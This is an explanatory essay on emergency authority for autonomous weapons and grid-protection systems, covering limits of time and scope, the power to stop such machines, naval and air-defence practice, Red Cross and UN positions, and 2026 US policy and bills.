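# Emergency authority for autonomous systems in the military and critical infrastructure: limits in time and scope, and the power to stop

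## What emergency authority for a machine means

Emergency authority for an autonomous system is permission to act in an emergency without a review or approval that would otherwise have to come first. An autonomous system is a machine that, once switched on, selects its own actions based on what its sensors detect. Armed forces use such machines to shoot down missiles and drones. Electricity companies use them to balance supply against demand, and to cut off part of a failing network before the failure spreads. In both settings, the checks that keep a dangerous machine within bounds take time, and an emergency may leave very little of it. An owner can keep the check and risk acting too late, or drop it altogether. A third, more awkward option is to drop the check but limit how long the machine may act alone, where and against what, and ensure that somebody can halt it.

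### Three permissions

Emergency authority can mean any of three permissions, and people who disagree about it are often talking about different ones. Permission to field a system lets its owner put it into service before it has passed its full prior review, which consists of the usual tests, legal opinions and policy checks. Permission to act lets a system already in service take a particular action without action approval, which is a person's prior consent to that action. Permission to order a stop lets its holder halt the machine once it has begun. An official can grant any one of these without granting the others.

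American policy on shooting down drones shows how easily fielding a system can be confused with letting it act. On September 28, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), signed a memorandum meant to get counter-drone equipment to troops faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk, so that units can use a system while the longer paperwork continues. Lawyers should finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. If an approving office has not answered in 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's front office.

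The department added, in a release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, that the existing rules on operational use remain unchanged. A base commander may therefore receive a jammer months earlier but still need the same authority to switch it on. The separation between supplying equipment and authorizing its use is not complete, since Hegseth also put pressure on the people who grant that authority. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that, in a corrected version of the memo, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction".

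Letting many people stop a military AI system is risky, because a mistaken or hostile stop could leave soldiers without a defence in the middle of an attack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) therefore requires security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. However, the company that built a system may well be the first to notice that it is malfunctioning, and it would have to ask before switching it off.

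### Approval and supervision

A machine that acts without approval may still be supervised. A human is usually said to be "in the loop" if the machine must wait for the human to approve the particular action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts while the human watches and can stop it.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, call this the crucial distinction and place it within a scheme of four modes. The other two modes are full automation, which involves less human control than supervision, and "human in command", which involves more than approval. Under full automation, no person takes part in routine operation, and preset safety limits constrain the machine. Under human in command, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the machine works only within them. Different modes suit different jobs on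 the same network. Balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds requires full automation because people are too slow. Predictive maintenance suits supervision, while restoring service after a failure calls for approval because an error can do major harm. Sharma and Pursiainen expect real systems to switch between modes or run several at once.

Much of the practical difference between a machine that needs approval and one that is only supervised appears when the human is absent or distracted. If the operator's screen freezes, the machine that needs approval does nothing, while the supervised machine carries on unless its designers have made it stop when the link drops. A machine's default on silence is what it does when no instruction reaches it. Somebody has to choose that default before the emergency, even if they don't realize they are doing so.

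The hardware doesn't determine which arrangement applies, either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator supervising "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which is approval. Moving such a drone from approval to supervision might take little more than a new procedure and a changed setting, and a commander would be most tempted to make that change in an emergency.

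US policy would not necessarily prevent this either. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no US rule requires a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one. The US directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard. Military doctrine has also begun to move towards supervision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true for now, because the doctrine describes the future.

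### A missile battery and a relay

In a hypothetical example, a battery of small missiles guards a power station against drones. Normally, a duty officer approves every shot. In an emergency, the battery may fire without approval for ten minutes, within three kilometres of the station, and only at drones.

The case for that rule is that an officer has much less time for each drone when several come at once. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in 108 seconds. With only one drone, the officer has time to look, think and perhaps telephone somebody. If ten arrive together, an officer who takes them in turn has less than eleven seconds for each.

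The second machine is a relay, an automatic switch at a nearby substation. When customers draw more electricity than the power stations supply, the frequency of the current falls. If it falls far enough, the generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole network may lose power. The relay prevents this by disconnecting some customers within a fraction of a second, without anyone's approval. This is the milder of the two cases, because the relay is not a weapon and engineers can reconnect a district afterwards, whereas nobody can bring back an aircraft that a missile has destroyed. Still, cutting the power could harm someone who depends on an electric ventilator at home.

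### The five parts of a bounded authority

To keep an authority like the battery's within bounds, whoever grants it has to specify five things: what triggers it, what it covers, when it expires, how it can be interrupted and how its use is reviewed afterward. The battery's rule specifies only the scope and expiry. It leaves open what starts the ten minutes, who can stop the firing, and who examines the result.

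The trigger is the condition that switches the authority on. For the relay it can be a number, such as a frequency below 49 hertz on a network that should run at 50. For the battery it is a judgement that hostile drones are attacking, which can be wrong. In February 2026 the US military used a laser near El Paso, Texas, to shoot down a drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. The agencies involved later called the drone "seemingly threatening", according to KIOS's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The border agency had not told the Pentagon that its aircraft would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*, and the same laser system had recently targeted a party balloon that its users mistook for a drug cartel's drone. Neither outlet described the laser as acting by itself, which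 makes the episode more worrying for the battery, because "seemingly threatening" was a poor trigger even with people there to apply it.

Scope covers the targets, the places, the kinds of action and the amount of action. The battery's rule is incomplete here too, because it sets no limit on the number of missiles. Terms that look exact on paper can also prove ambiguous in use. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group" does not settle whether the drones may now hunt single tanks across the area. If the swarm then hits something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is accountable. "Drones only" is similarly ambiguous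 at the power station, because the station's own engineers may fly a drone to inspect the pylons.

Expiry is the point at which the authority ends unless someone renews it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lets the second-ranking official at the Pentagon waive senior review of an autonomous weapon in urgent military need, but it sets no date on which the waiver lapses. A weapon that skipped review can therefore remain in service after the urgency has passed, because no one has to look at it again. Expiry also creates a risk. If the raid on the power station lasts eleven minutes and outlasts the authority, the battery goes back to waiting for approval while drones are still inbound. Somebody must be able to renew the authority quickly, but automatic renewal would amount to having no expiry.

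Interruption means halting the machine's action after it has begun. The 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the war in Libya, which Just Security summarises, described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone was fully autonomous. But if it had no data connection, no operator could have called off an attack on fighters who had begun to surrender. A stop must also come in time. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Every action reaches a point after which nobody can stop it, and for the battery that point may come within seconds of launch. Stopping also requires a safe state, in which the halted machine does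 no further harm. A halted battery will not fire at anything by mistake, but it leaves the power station open to attack.

Later review examines, after the event, what the machine did and whether the emergency justified it. It matters most for systems that skipped some of their checks at the start, because watching them in use is then the main way to find what the checks would have found. An owner who does not monitor a system has little to review after it goes wrong. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,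 report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the three officials' answers do not show that their systems will go unmonitored.

What the owner chooses to record also matters. Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The military must also notify the aviation regulator of any counter-drone action inside US airspace, so there is a record of uses too, but in a different office. A reviewer who saw only the refusals would learn far more about the harm caused by caution than about the harm caused by haste.

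### Four views and the questions between them

There are four competing views on how to set these terms. One is that machines should act first, because the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the doctrine that NDTV described. Another is that a person must approve the machine's actions even in an emergency. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* quotes Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, on the "fundamental ethical concern" of leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm. Some lawyers and legislators would keep the ordinary rule but allow exceptions, each with an end date and a report. Others would build the limits into the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that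 checks an AI agent's authority before each act and refers anything outside that authority to a named person.

Four questions divide these views. The first is whether a person has too little time to decide, which is the main disagreement between those who would let the machine act first and those who insist on approval. The second is whether emergency powers end when they should, which determines how far anyone can rely on a legal exception. The third is whether people can stop a machine quickly and safely, which determines how useful supervision is once approval is no longer required. The fourth is who may order a stop and what limits that power, which must be settled whichever view prevails.

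## The case for letting machines act first

Most people who would let machines act first still want a human to decide. They would have a commander or an engineer make the decision in advance, with time to think, and let the machine carry it out later, when there is no time to deliberate. Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) make the military argument in *The Autonomous Battlefield*: "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

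Speed is one reason Petraeus and Flanagan give for letting machines act first. They expect an army whose commanders study options, deliberate and pass orders down to drone pilots to miss openings that an enemy's machines can exploit by coordinating among themselves. Jamming is another reason. Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the control link will fail within minutes. After that, nobody can approve anything, so a drone that must wait for approval is useless, while one that falls back on its own software may finish its mission. When Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026, drones that could find and strike a target without an operator's continuous control numbered only in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones.

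The commander's work would shift from steering machines to writing their instructions. The instructions would set out the permitted targets, the area, the time limit, the prohibited actions, the conditions for aborting, and what the machine should do in situations the commander did not foresee. In one example, a commander authorizes machines to strike armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Commanders would still watch the mission and could call it off as long as the communications link held. Petraeus and Flanagan compare this to delegating to a trusted subordinate, except that software needs its limits spelled out much more fully. Petraeus and Flanagan would also reserve some decisions for people, such as when to escalate.

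### Ships and bases

Navies have delegated in this way for decades. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first put on a ship in 1980, as a last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the US Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun can, without help, search for and detect an object, evaluate the threat, track it, fire, and assess whether it has destroyed the target. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Phalanx with the Aegis and Patriot systems, all of which can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Phalanx is also limited by its ammunition, since a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at 4,500 rounds a minute. An adapted version on land defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and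 maintains the Navy's ships. US policy exempts supervised defensive weapons of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

Aegis, which links a warship's radar to its missiles, allows finer control. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes four settings.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the objects that the radar has detected | Carry out the engagement directly |
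| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Handles more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets its parameters | Nothing, but a person can step in to stop it |

A ship can use different settings against different threats at once, for instance Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may arrive with less warning.

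The rules for what the computer may fire at take months to prepare. Before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior sailors drafts them with the region and the likely enemy in mind, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew switches the rules on with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything in the area would trigger them in peacetime. Only the captain may activate them with the weapons enabled, or delegate that power in writing to the officer on watch. Activating them takes seconds. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no rules active, provided they were tested and ready.

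Galluch had a crew demonstrate the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special launched the missiles within a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer held a key that could cut all power to the launchers. The officer turned it to allow the shot and turned it back as soon as the missile had gone. In a final run, the crew destroyed their own missile in mid-flight. The written rules thus set the trigger and scope of the system's authority, and the key and abort button let the crew interrupt it. The authority had no time limit and lasted until the officer turned the key back, so ending it depended on the officer being there.

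A manual shot is already quick, so Galluch's case for Auto-Special rests mainly on the number of missiles. He said manual control works for one or two, but a watch of ten or twelve people also directing fighters and shooting at patrol boats can miss something when several missiles arrive from different angles. Others put more weight on speed. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who managed Aegis missile defence, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that his engineers worked in milliseconds and that any delay could be lethal. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops the system and has an interest in selling automation, said there was "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He expected crews to rely more on the automation and to use "command by negation", in which the machine goes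 ahead unless somebody vetoes it. He also said that Aegis could in theory already run fully autonomously, and that how far it does depends on the crews' trust.

People under pressure also make mistakes that a well-written rule might avoid. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis warship fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on its normal route and transmitting its identification signal. Scharre argues that an Aegis system following well-crafted rules should not have fired at it. Nobody can test that claim, but if it is right, letting the machine act first could sometimes lead to less shooting.

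### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews work under standing permissions even when a person fires every weapon. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, describes these permissions in an opinion article for Blaze Media (2026). A commander sets one of three "weapons control statuses". Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

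Tight and free differ in how they treat an unknown object. Under tight, the battery at the power station would not shoot at a drone it could not identify. Under free, it would shoot, and the station's engineers would lose their inspection drone unless the battery could recognize it as friendly.

Thibeau would apply the same statuses to autonomous weapons. A soldier under weapons free does not ask permission for each shot, because the commander made the controlling judgement when setting the status, and Thibeau sees no reason to treat a machine differently. The commander would be responsible for the consequences in both cases. The public could also hold a named officer accountable for setting a status more easily than it could trace responsibility through an algorithm.

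Thibeau's version of weapons hold differs from the one soldiers follow, though. Soldiers under hold may fire in self-defence without an order, but Thibeau would require an autonomous weapon to wait for a person to authorize each engagement. That leaves open whether the machine may fire by itself to protect the troops beside it, the emergency in which they would most want it to act.

### Relays and load shedding

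On a power grid, an engineer decides long in advance what current counts as a fault and how long a protective relay should wait before responding. The relay measures the current on a line. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit, the current jumps and the relay makes a circuit breaker open, often within about a tenth of a second, before the fault can damage equipment or spread.

The relay at the substation carries out under-frequency load shedding in stages. When supply suddenly falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the frequency drops by roughly *f* × *d* ÷ (2*H*) hertz per second, where *f* is the normal frequency, *d* is the shortfall as a share of demand, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could meet that demand. On a 50-hertz network where *H* is five seconds, a 10% shortfall makes the frequency fall by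 half a hertz per second, so it reaches 49 hertz in two seconds.

Suppose engineers have set one group of relays to act at 49 hertz and another at 48.8. Each group disconnects 5% of demand after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so that a momentary dip does not set it off. The first disconnection comes at 48.9 hertz and halves the rate at which the frequency is falling. The second comes at 48.75 hertz and stops the fall by bringing demand back into line with supply. This happens 2.8 seconds after the original failure, too soon for an operator to have made a telephone call. Real networks use more stages, and their settings vary, but a first threshold up to about one hertz below normal and delays of a few tenths of a second or less are typical.

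### Cyber defence

An attack on a network's computers can leave as little time to respond as a fault on its lines. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, give the example of a grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while authorizing that step takes minutes or longer. People would therefore have to exercise their authority in advance, through the system's design.

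In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) sets out what that advance decision should contain. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", the class of actions the machine may take and the bounds on them. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. The machine takes those actions at full speed while a person can veto or halt them, and auditors check a sample afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, and if there is no time to get it, the machine may not act.

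Blocking a suspicious source of traffic falls inside the envelope if the block lifts automatically. Disconnecting a working server qualifies only if it can be restored automatically and someone has tested the restoration. Changing the envelope always requires a person.

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Requiring approval can also cause errors, because people who receive hundreds of requests start approving them without looking. Ghanem argues that auditing a sample of well-bounded actions would catch more mistakes. The framework is a design proposal that Ghanem has not reported testing, but a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives some evidence of what such machines can do. Automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68%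 of those they found. That repair rate is impressive, but it is also low enough to be a good reason to require that repairs can be undone.

An action that its owner can reverse may still do lasting harm to somebody else. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that blocking or rerouting traffic on one grid may disrupt a neighbouring operator before anyone has told them, and lifting the block later does not undo that disruption. They also note that current practice forbids a cyber-defence system to change the logic of protective relays, or to operate physical switches, without human authorization. Yet a simple relay may cut off a whole district without human authorization. Engineers can predict what the relay will do, and that seems to matter more than how sophisticated a system is.

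### The 2026 doctrine and a new command

The US armed forces have begun to extend the argument from defence to attack. In April 2026, they approved their revised doctrine on joint targeting, the process of choosing what to fire at, without a public announcement. In it, they expect AI to start actions under human monitoring and to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

The document is more cautious than that vision suggests. According to NDTV, it warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever automated tool they use. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

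The Pentagon official who commented on the revision also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That is hard to reconcile with the Navy's own description of Phalanx. Perhaps the department does not count an automatic gun as AI, or perhaps it counts switching the gun on as the decision. Supporters of letting machines act first would defend the statement in the second way. But the official's assurance would then rule out very little, because a commander who set the conditions an hour earlier and left the room would still be "in charge" of the strike.

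The Pentagon plans to create a headquarters for this approach, Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes Hegseth's reason for creating it: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He was referring mainly to the process of buying equipment. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on guidance dated November 30 that describes the command's mission as rapidly building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach an initial capability by October 1. These plans concern permission to field machines and do not by themselves let any machine fire without approval.

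How much the command can do without Congress is unsettled. Vincent reports that creating it requires authorization in law. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Under the November guidance, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

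The testing plan is more troubling for anyone who relies on the Aegis record. Military Times reports that the project preparing the command will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and will use the results to choose which ones to expand. An Aegis crew, by contrast, tests its rules with the weapons disabled before it needs them. Combat may expose faults that no exercise would, but the weapons would be live when those faults appeared.

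### Harder targets and irreversible actions

Machines have long acted first against missiles and line faults, but that is weak evidence that they can do so against other targets, because much of that success came from the targets being easy to identify. A relay only has to measure a current, and a fault caused by lightning involves no deception. A supersonic missile heading for a warship resembles little else in the sky. But a truck on a road could belong to either army or to a farmer, and an enemy has every reason to disguise it. Petraeus and Flanagan themselves note that the Chinese military has published doctrine on corrupting the data that an opponent's AI depends on. A mistaken power cut is also easier to reverse than a mistaken strike, since a district that loses power can have it back within hours.

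Scharre argues that how much damage a machine can do before a person can step in matters more than how often it errs. He therefore rejects the common argument that a machine should act if it errs less often than a person. On an Aegis ship, the officer with the key keeps the potential damage small. Only range, endurance, sensors and ammunition limit the damage from a fully autonomous weapon that nobody can recall. Copies of the same machine also share the same flaws, so a whole fleet might repeat one error, whereas a different officer might have judged differently. Scharre attributes the safe record of Aegis in the decades after the Vincennes to crews who supervise it closely and do not trust it blindly. The record is therefore good evidence for automation under close supervision, but much weaker evidence for automation without it.

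Ghanem's rules for software support the same conclusion if applied to weapons. Under those rules, a machine may take an irreversible action in a hurry only when an independent check can confirm that the action is right. An incoming missile's speed and course come close to providing such a check, but no comparable check can show whether a man in a street is a fighter.

Proponents mostly accept these differences and would write them into the terms of the permission. Thibeau contrasts the Taiwan Strait in a declared war, where he expects few civilian ships and large, unmistakable targets, with downtown Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets. Autonomous weapons could operate under "weapons tight" or "weapons free" in the strait, but only under "weapons hold" in the city. The 500-metre rule around hospitals and schools applies the same logic on a smaller scale. Some targeting experts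 also hope AI will reduce mistaken identity, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

This is a good reply to the charge of recklessness, but it relies on commanders to recognize a simple environment. An environment at sea isn't necessarily simple, since the Vincennes was at sea when its crew shot down the airliner. Thibeau's strait is simple only while civilian ships stay away, and a status set in the morning may be wrong once a ferry appears in the afternoon.

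Jamming creates a further difficulty, because human confirmation near a hospital requires a working link, and Petraeus and Flanagan's argument begins with the enemy cutting it. For the rule to have any effect, a drone that is out of contact and finds a target 400 metres from a hospital must hold its fire. Its side then has to wait for approval, which Petraeus and Flanagan say loses wars. They also concede that two sides' machines could answer each other's attacks and, within minutes, escalate to an exchange that no commander had intended. Limits on area and time might not prevent that, because every machine could stay within its instructions throughout.

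## The case for human approval even in an emergency

Some people would require human approval for certain actions even in an emergency, above all killing people and using nuclear weapons, and accept that a machine made to wait will sometimes act too late. Their position gives little reason to stop a relay from cutting power to a district, and some of its leading advocates would let an air-defense battery fire at incoming missiles without approval, within strict limits.

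### Why a person should decide

The moral argument is that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic gave a reason in an earlier briefing paper: robots "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life" (quoted in The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*). If that is right, the argument holds even against a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. But a soldier who approves a target on a screen within five seconds may not be thinking about the worth of a life either, and an emergency leaves the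 least time to do so.

The legal argument starts from international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. A truck might be a lawful target on an empty road but not outside a school. But the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, according to *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user must therefore judge whether an attack is lawful without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

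That judgement is still possible when a system operates for ten minutes over an empty field, but close to impossible when it operates for a week over a city. So the legal argument is a good reason for tight limits on time and area, but a weaker one for requiring approval of each shot. The argument also depends on what machines can do, which may change. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a UN meeting in September 2026 that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons already offered humanitarian advantages.

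The accountability argument is that when a machine chooses the target, no person has made the decision that went wrong. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross warned in a joint statement published by the ICRC that responsibility for errors "becomes harder to establish". Investigators can ask a soldier who shot a farmer what he saw, but if a machine shot the farmer, the officer who activated it may not have known the farmer was there. Thibeau proposed holding the officer who set the weapons status responsible. The public would then know who was responsible, but there may be no legal case against the officer, who may have chosen a reasonable status given the information available at the time.

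The institutional argument against an emergency exception is that it would cover most of the cases in which the approval rule makes a difference, since an army has little reason to skip approval unless it is under attack and short of time. The officials who declare the emergency may also be the ones who want to fire. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, and an official with that view is unlikely to read an exception narrowly. Taken alone, however, this argument would also count against "weapons hold", which has an emergency exception allowing soldiers to fire in self-defence, yet armies do not consider that status worthless.

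### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a new treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons rather than all of them. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The second is weapons designed or used to target humans directly.

The treaty would permit the rest within limits. The ICRC position calls for a combination of:

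- limits on what the weapon may target, for example only inherently military objects;
- limits on how long it may operate, over what area and on what scale, partly so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- limits on the situations of use, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- requirements for effective human supervision, and for timely intervention and deactivation.

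The position sets no number of minutes or kilometres for any of these limits. The battery at the power station would meet the limit on targets, since an attacking drone is a military object with nobody aboard. The rule's ten minutes and three kilometres would address duration and area. But the rule would not meet the limits on scale and supervision, because it doesn't cap the number of missiles or assign anyone to stop the firing. It might also fail the limit on situation, because engineers work at the station. If states adopted the strictest version of that limit, the battery could not defend the station autonomously.

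The ban on targeting humans also has an awkward boundary. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes it as a ban on applying force to persons directly "as opposed to against objects". A crewed tank is an object, so a machine could be allowed to destroy it and kill everybody inside. The moral argument can't easily justify treating the crew differently from soldiers on foot, though the legal argument at least partly can. A tank is recognizably military, whereas a man with a rifle may be a farmer or about to surrender.

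Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organizations, would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its other ban would cover weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, whereas the Red Cross's would cover unpredictable ones. A drone that can't receive orders after launch might still behave exactly as its makers predict. The Red Cross might then require supervision of the drone rather than ban it, while the coalition could call for an outright ban.

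Human Rights Watch, which belongs to the coalition's campaign, likewise wants the ban to cover systems that target people. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to UN delegates, Bonnie Docherty also asked for references to international human rights law. That could matter for police and border guards, who use force outside armed conflict.

### Where the UN talks stand

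States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

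The next review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, with a similar result. States gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

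Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules and that the US, Israel and Russia were among those that objected. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report drawing on The Guardian, describes Russia as leading the opposition and stalling from the first day. But diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates, though reluctant to accept a binding treaty, had looked for a compromise.

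The experts can already build on their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which resembles the Red Cross position on time and area. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, restrict it to "military objects", and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement. Neither the draft nor the Red Cross position includes figures for these limits.

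The draft is looser about stopping the weapon. States should ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. This wording could let a time limit replace the human power to stop the weapon. A drone that no operator can reach would comply if it destroyed itself after ten minutes, even though nobody could call off a mistaken attack before then.

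The draft's prohibitions cover attacks on civilians, and weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They don't include the Red Cross's ban on targeting people. The phrase "military objects", which might seem to protect soldiers on foot, appears only among the measures that states "should" take.

The expert group adopted a later version by consensus in September 2026. Russia and the United States had insisted on weakening it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to ethics, to predictability and reliability, and to the design and development of weapons. The omission of design and development matters in an emergency because a commander can't impose a limit that the weapon wasn't built to allow. Limits on time, space and scale were still in the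 draft on September 1, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions.

Even so, the text does not require approval of each attack. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the words "control and human judgment" not to require constant direct control over a weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate also said that a machine may act within parameters that a person authorized earlier, including to protect itself. Other states need not share this reading, but a state could evidently join the consensus while believing something close to the idea that machines may act first.

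### Two bills in Congress

The same looseness appears in the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill that Democrat Don Beyer introduced in 2026 with Republican Tom Barrett and Democrat Sara Jacobs. Beyer said that no machine should ever have the power to decide by itself to kill a human being. Yet the bill would make any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The "or" suggests that oversight alone would be enough. If a court or the Pentagon took "oversight" to include supervision, a machine could choose a person and fire while an operator only watched.

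The bill would also make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, but only for the first five years after it became law. The machine's authority has no end date. There may be a good reason to end the check, since better AI could make it unnecessary, but the requirement would lapse whether or not the AI had improved.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, or HALO Act, on June 8, 2026. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the bill would require autonomous weapons to operate within areas, sets of targets and timeframes that people had defined beforehand. A weapon that could not complete an engagement within those limits would have to break it off until an operator and a commander had reviewed the situation. The Pentagon would also have to designate an accountable commander for each engagement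 or class of engagements, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

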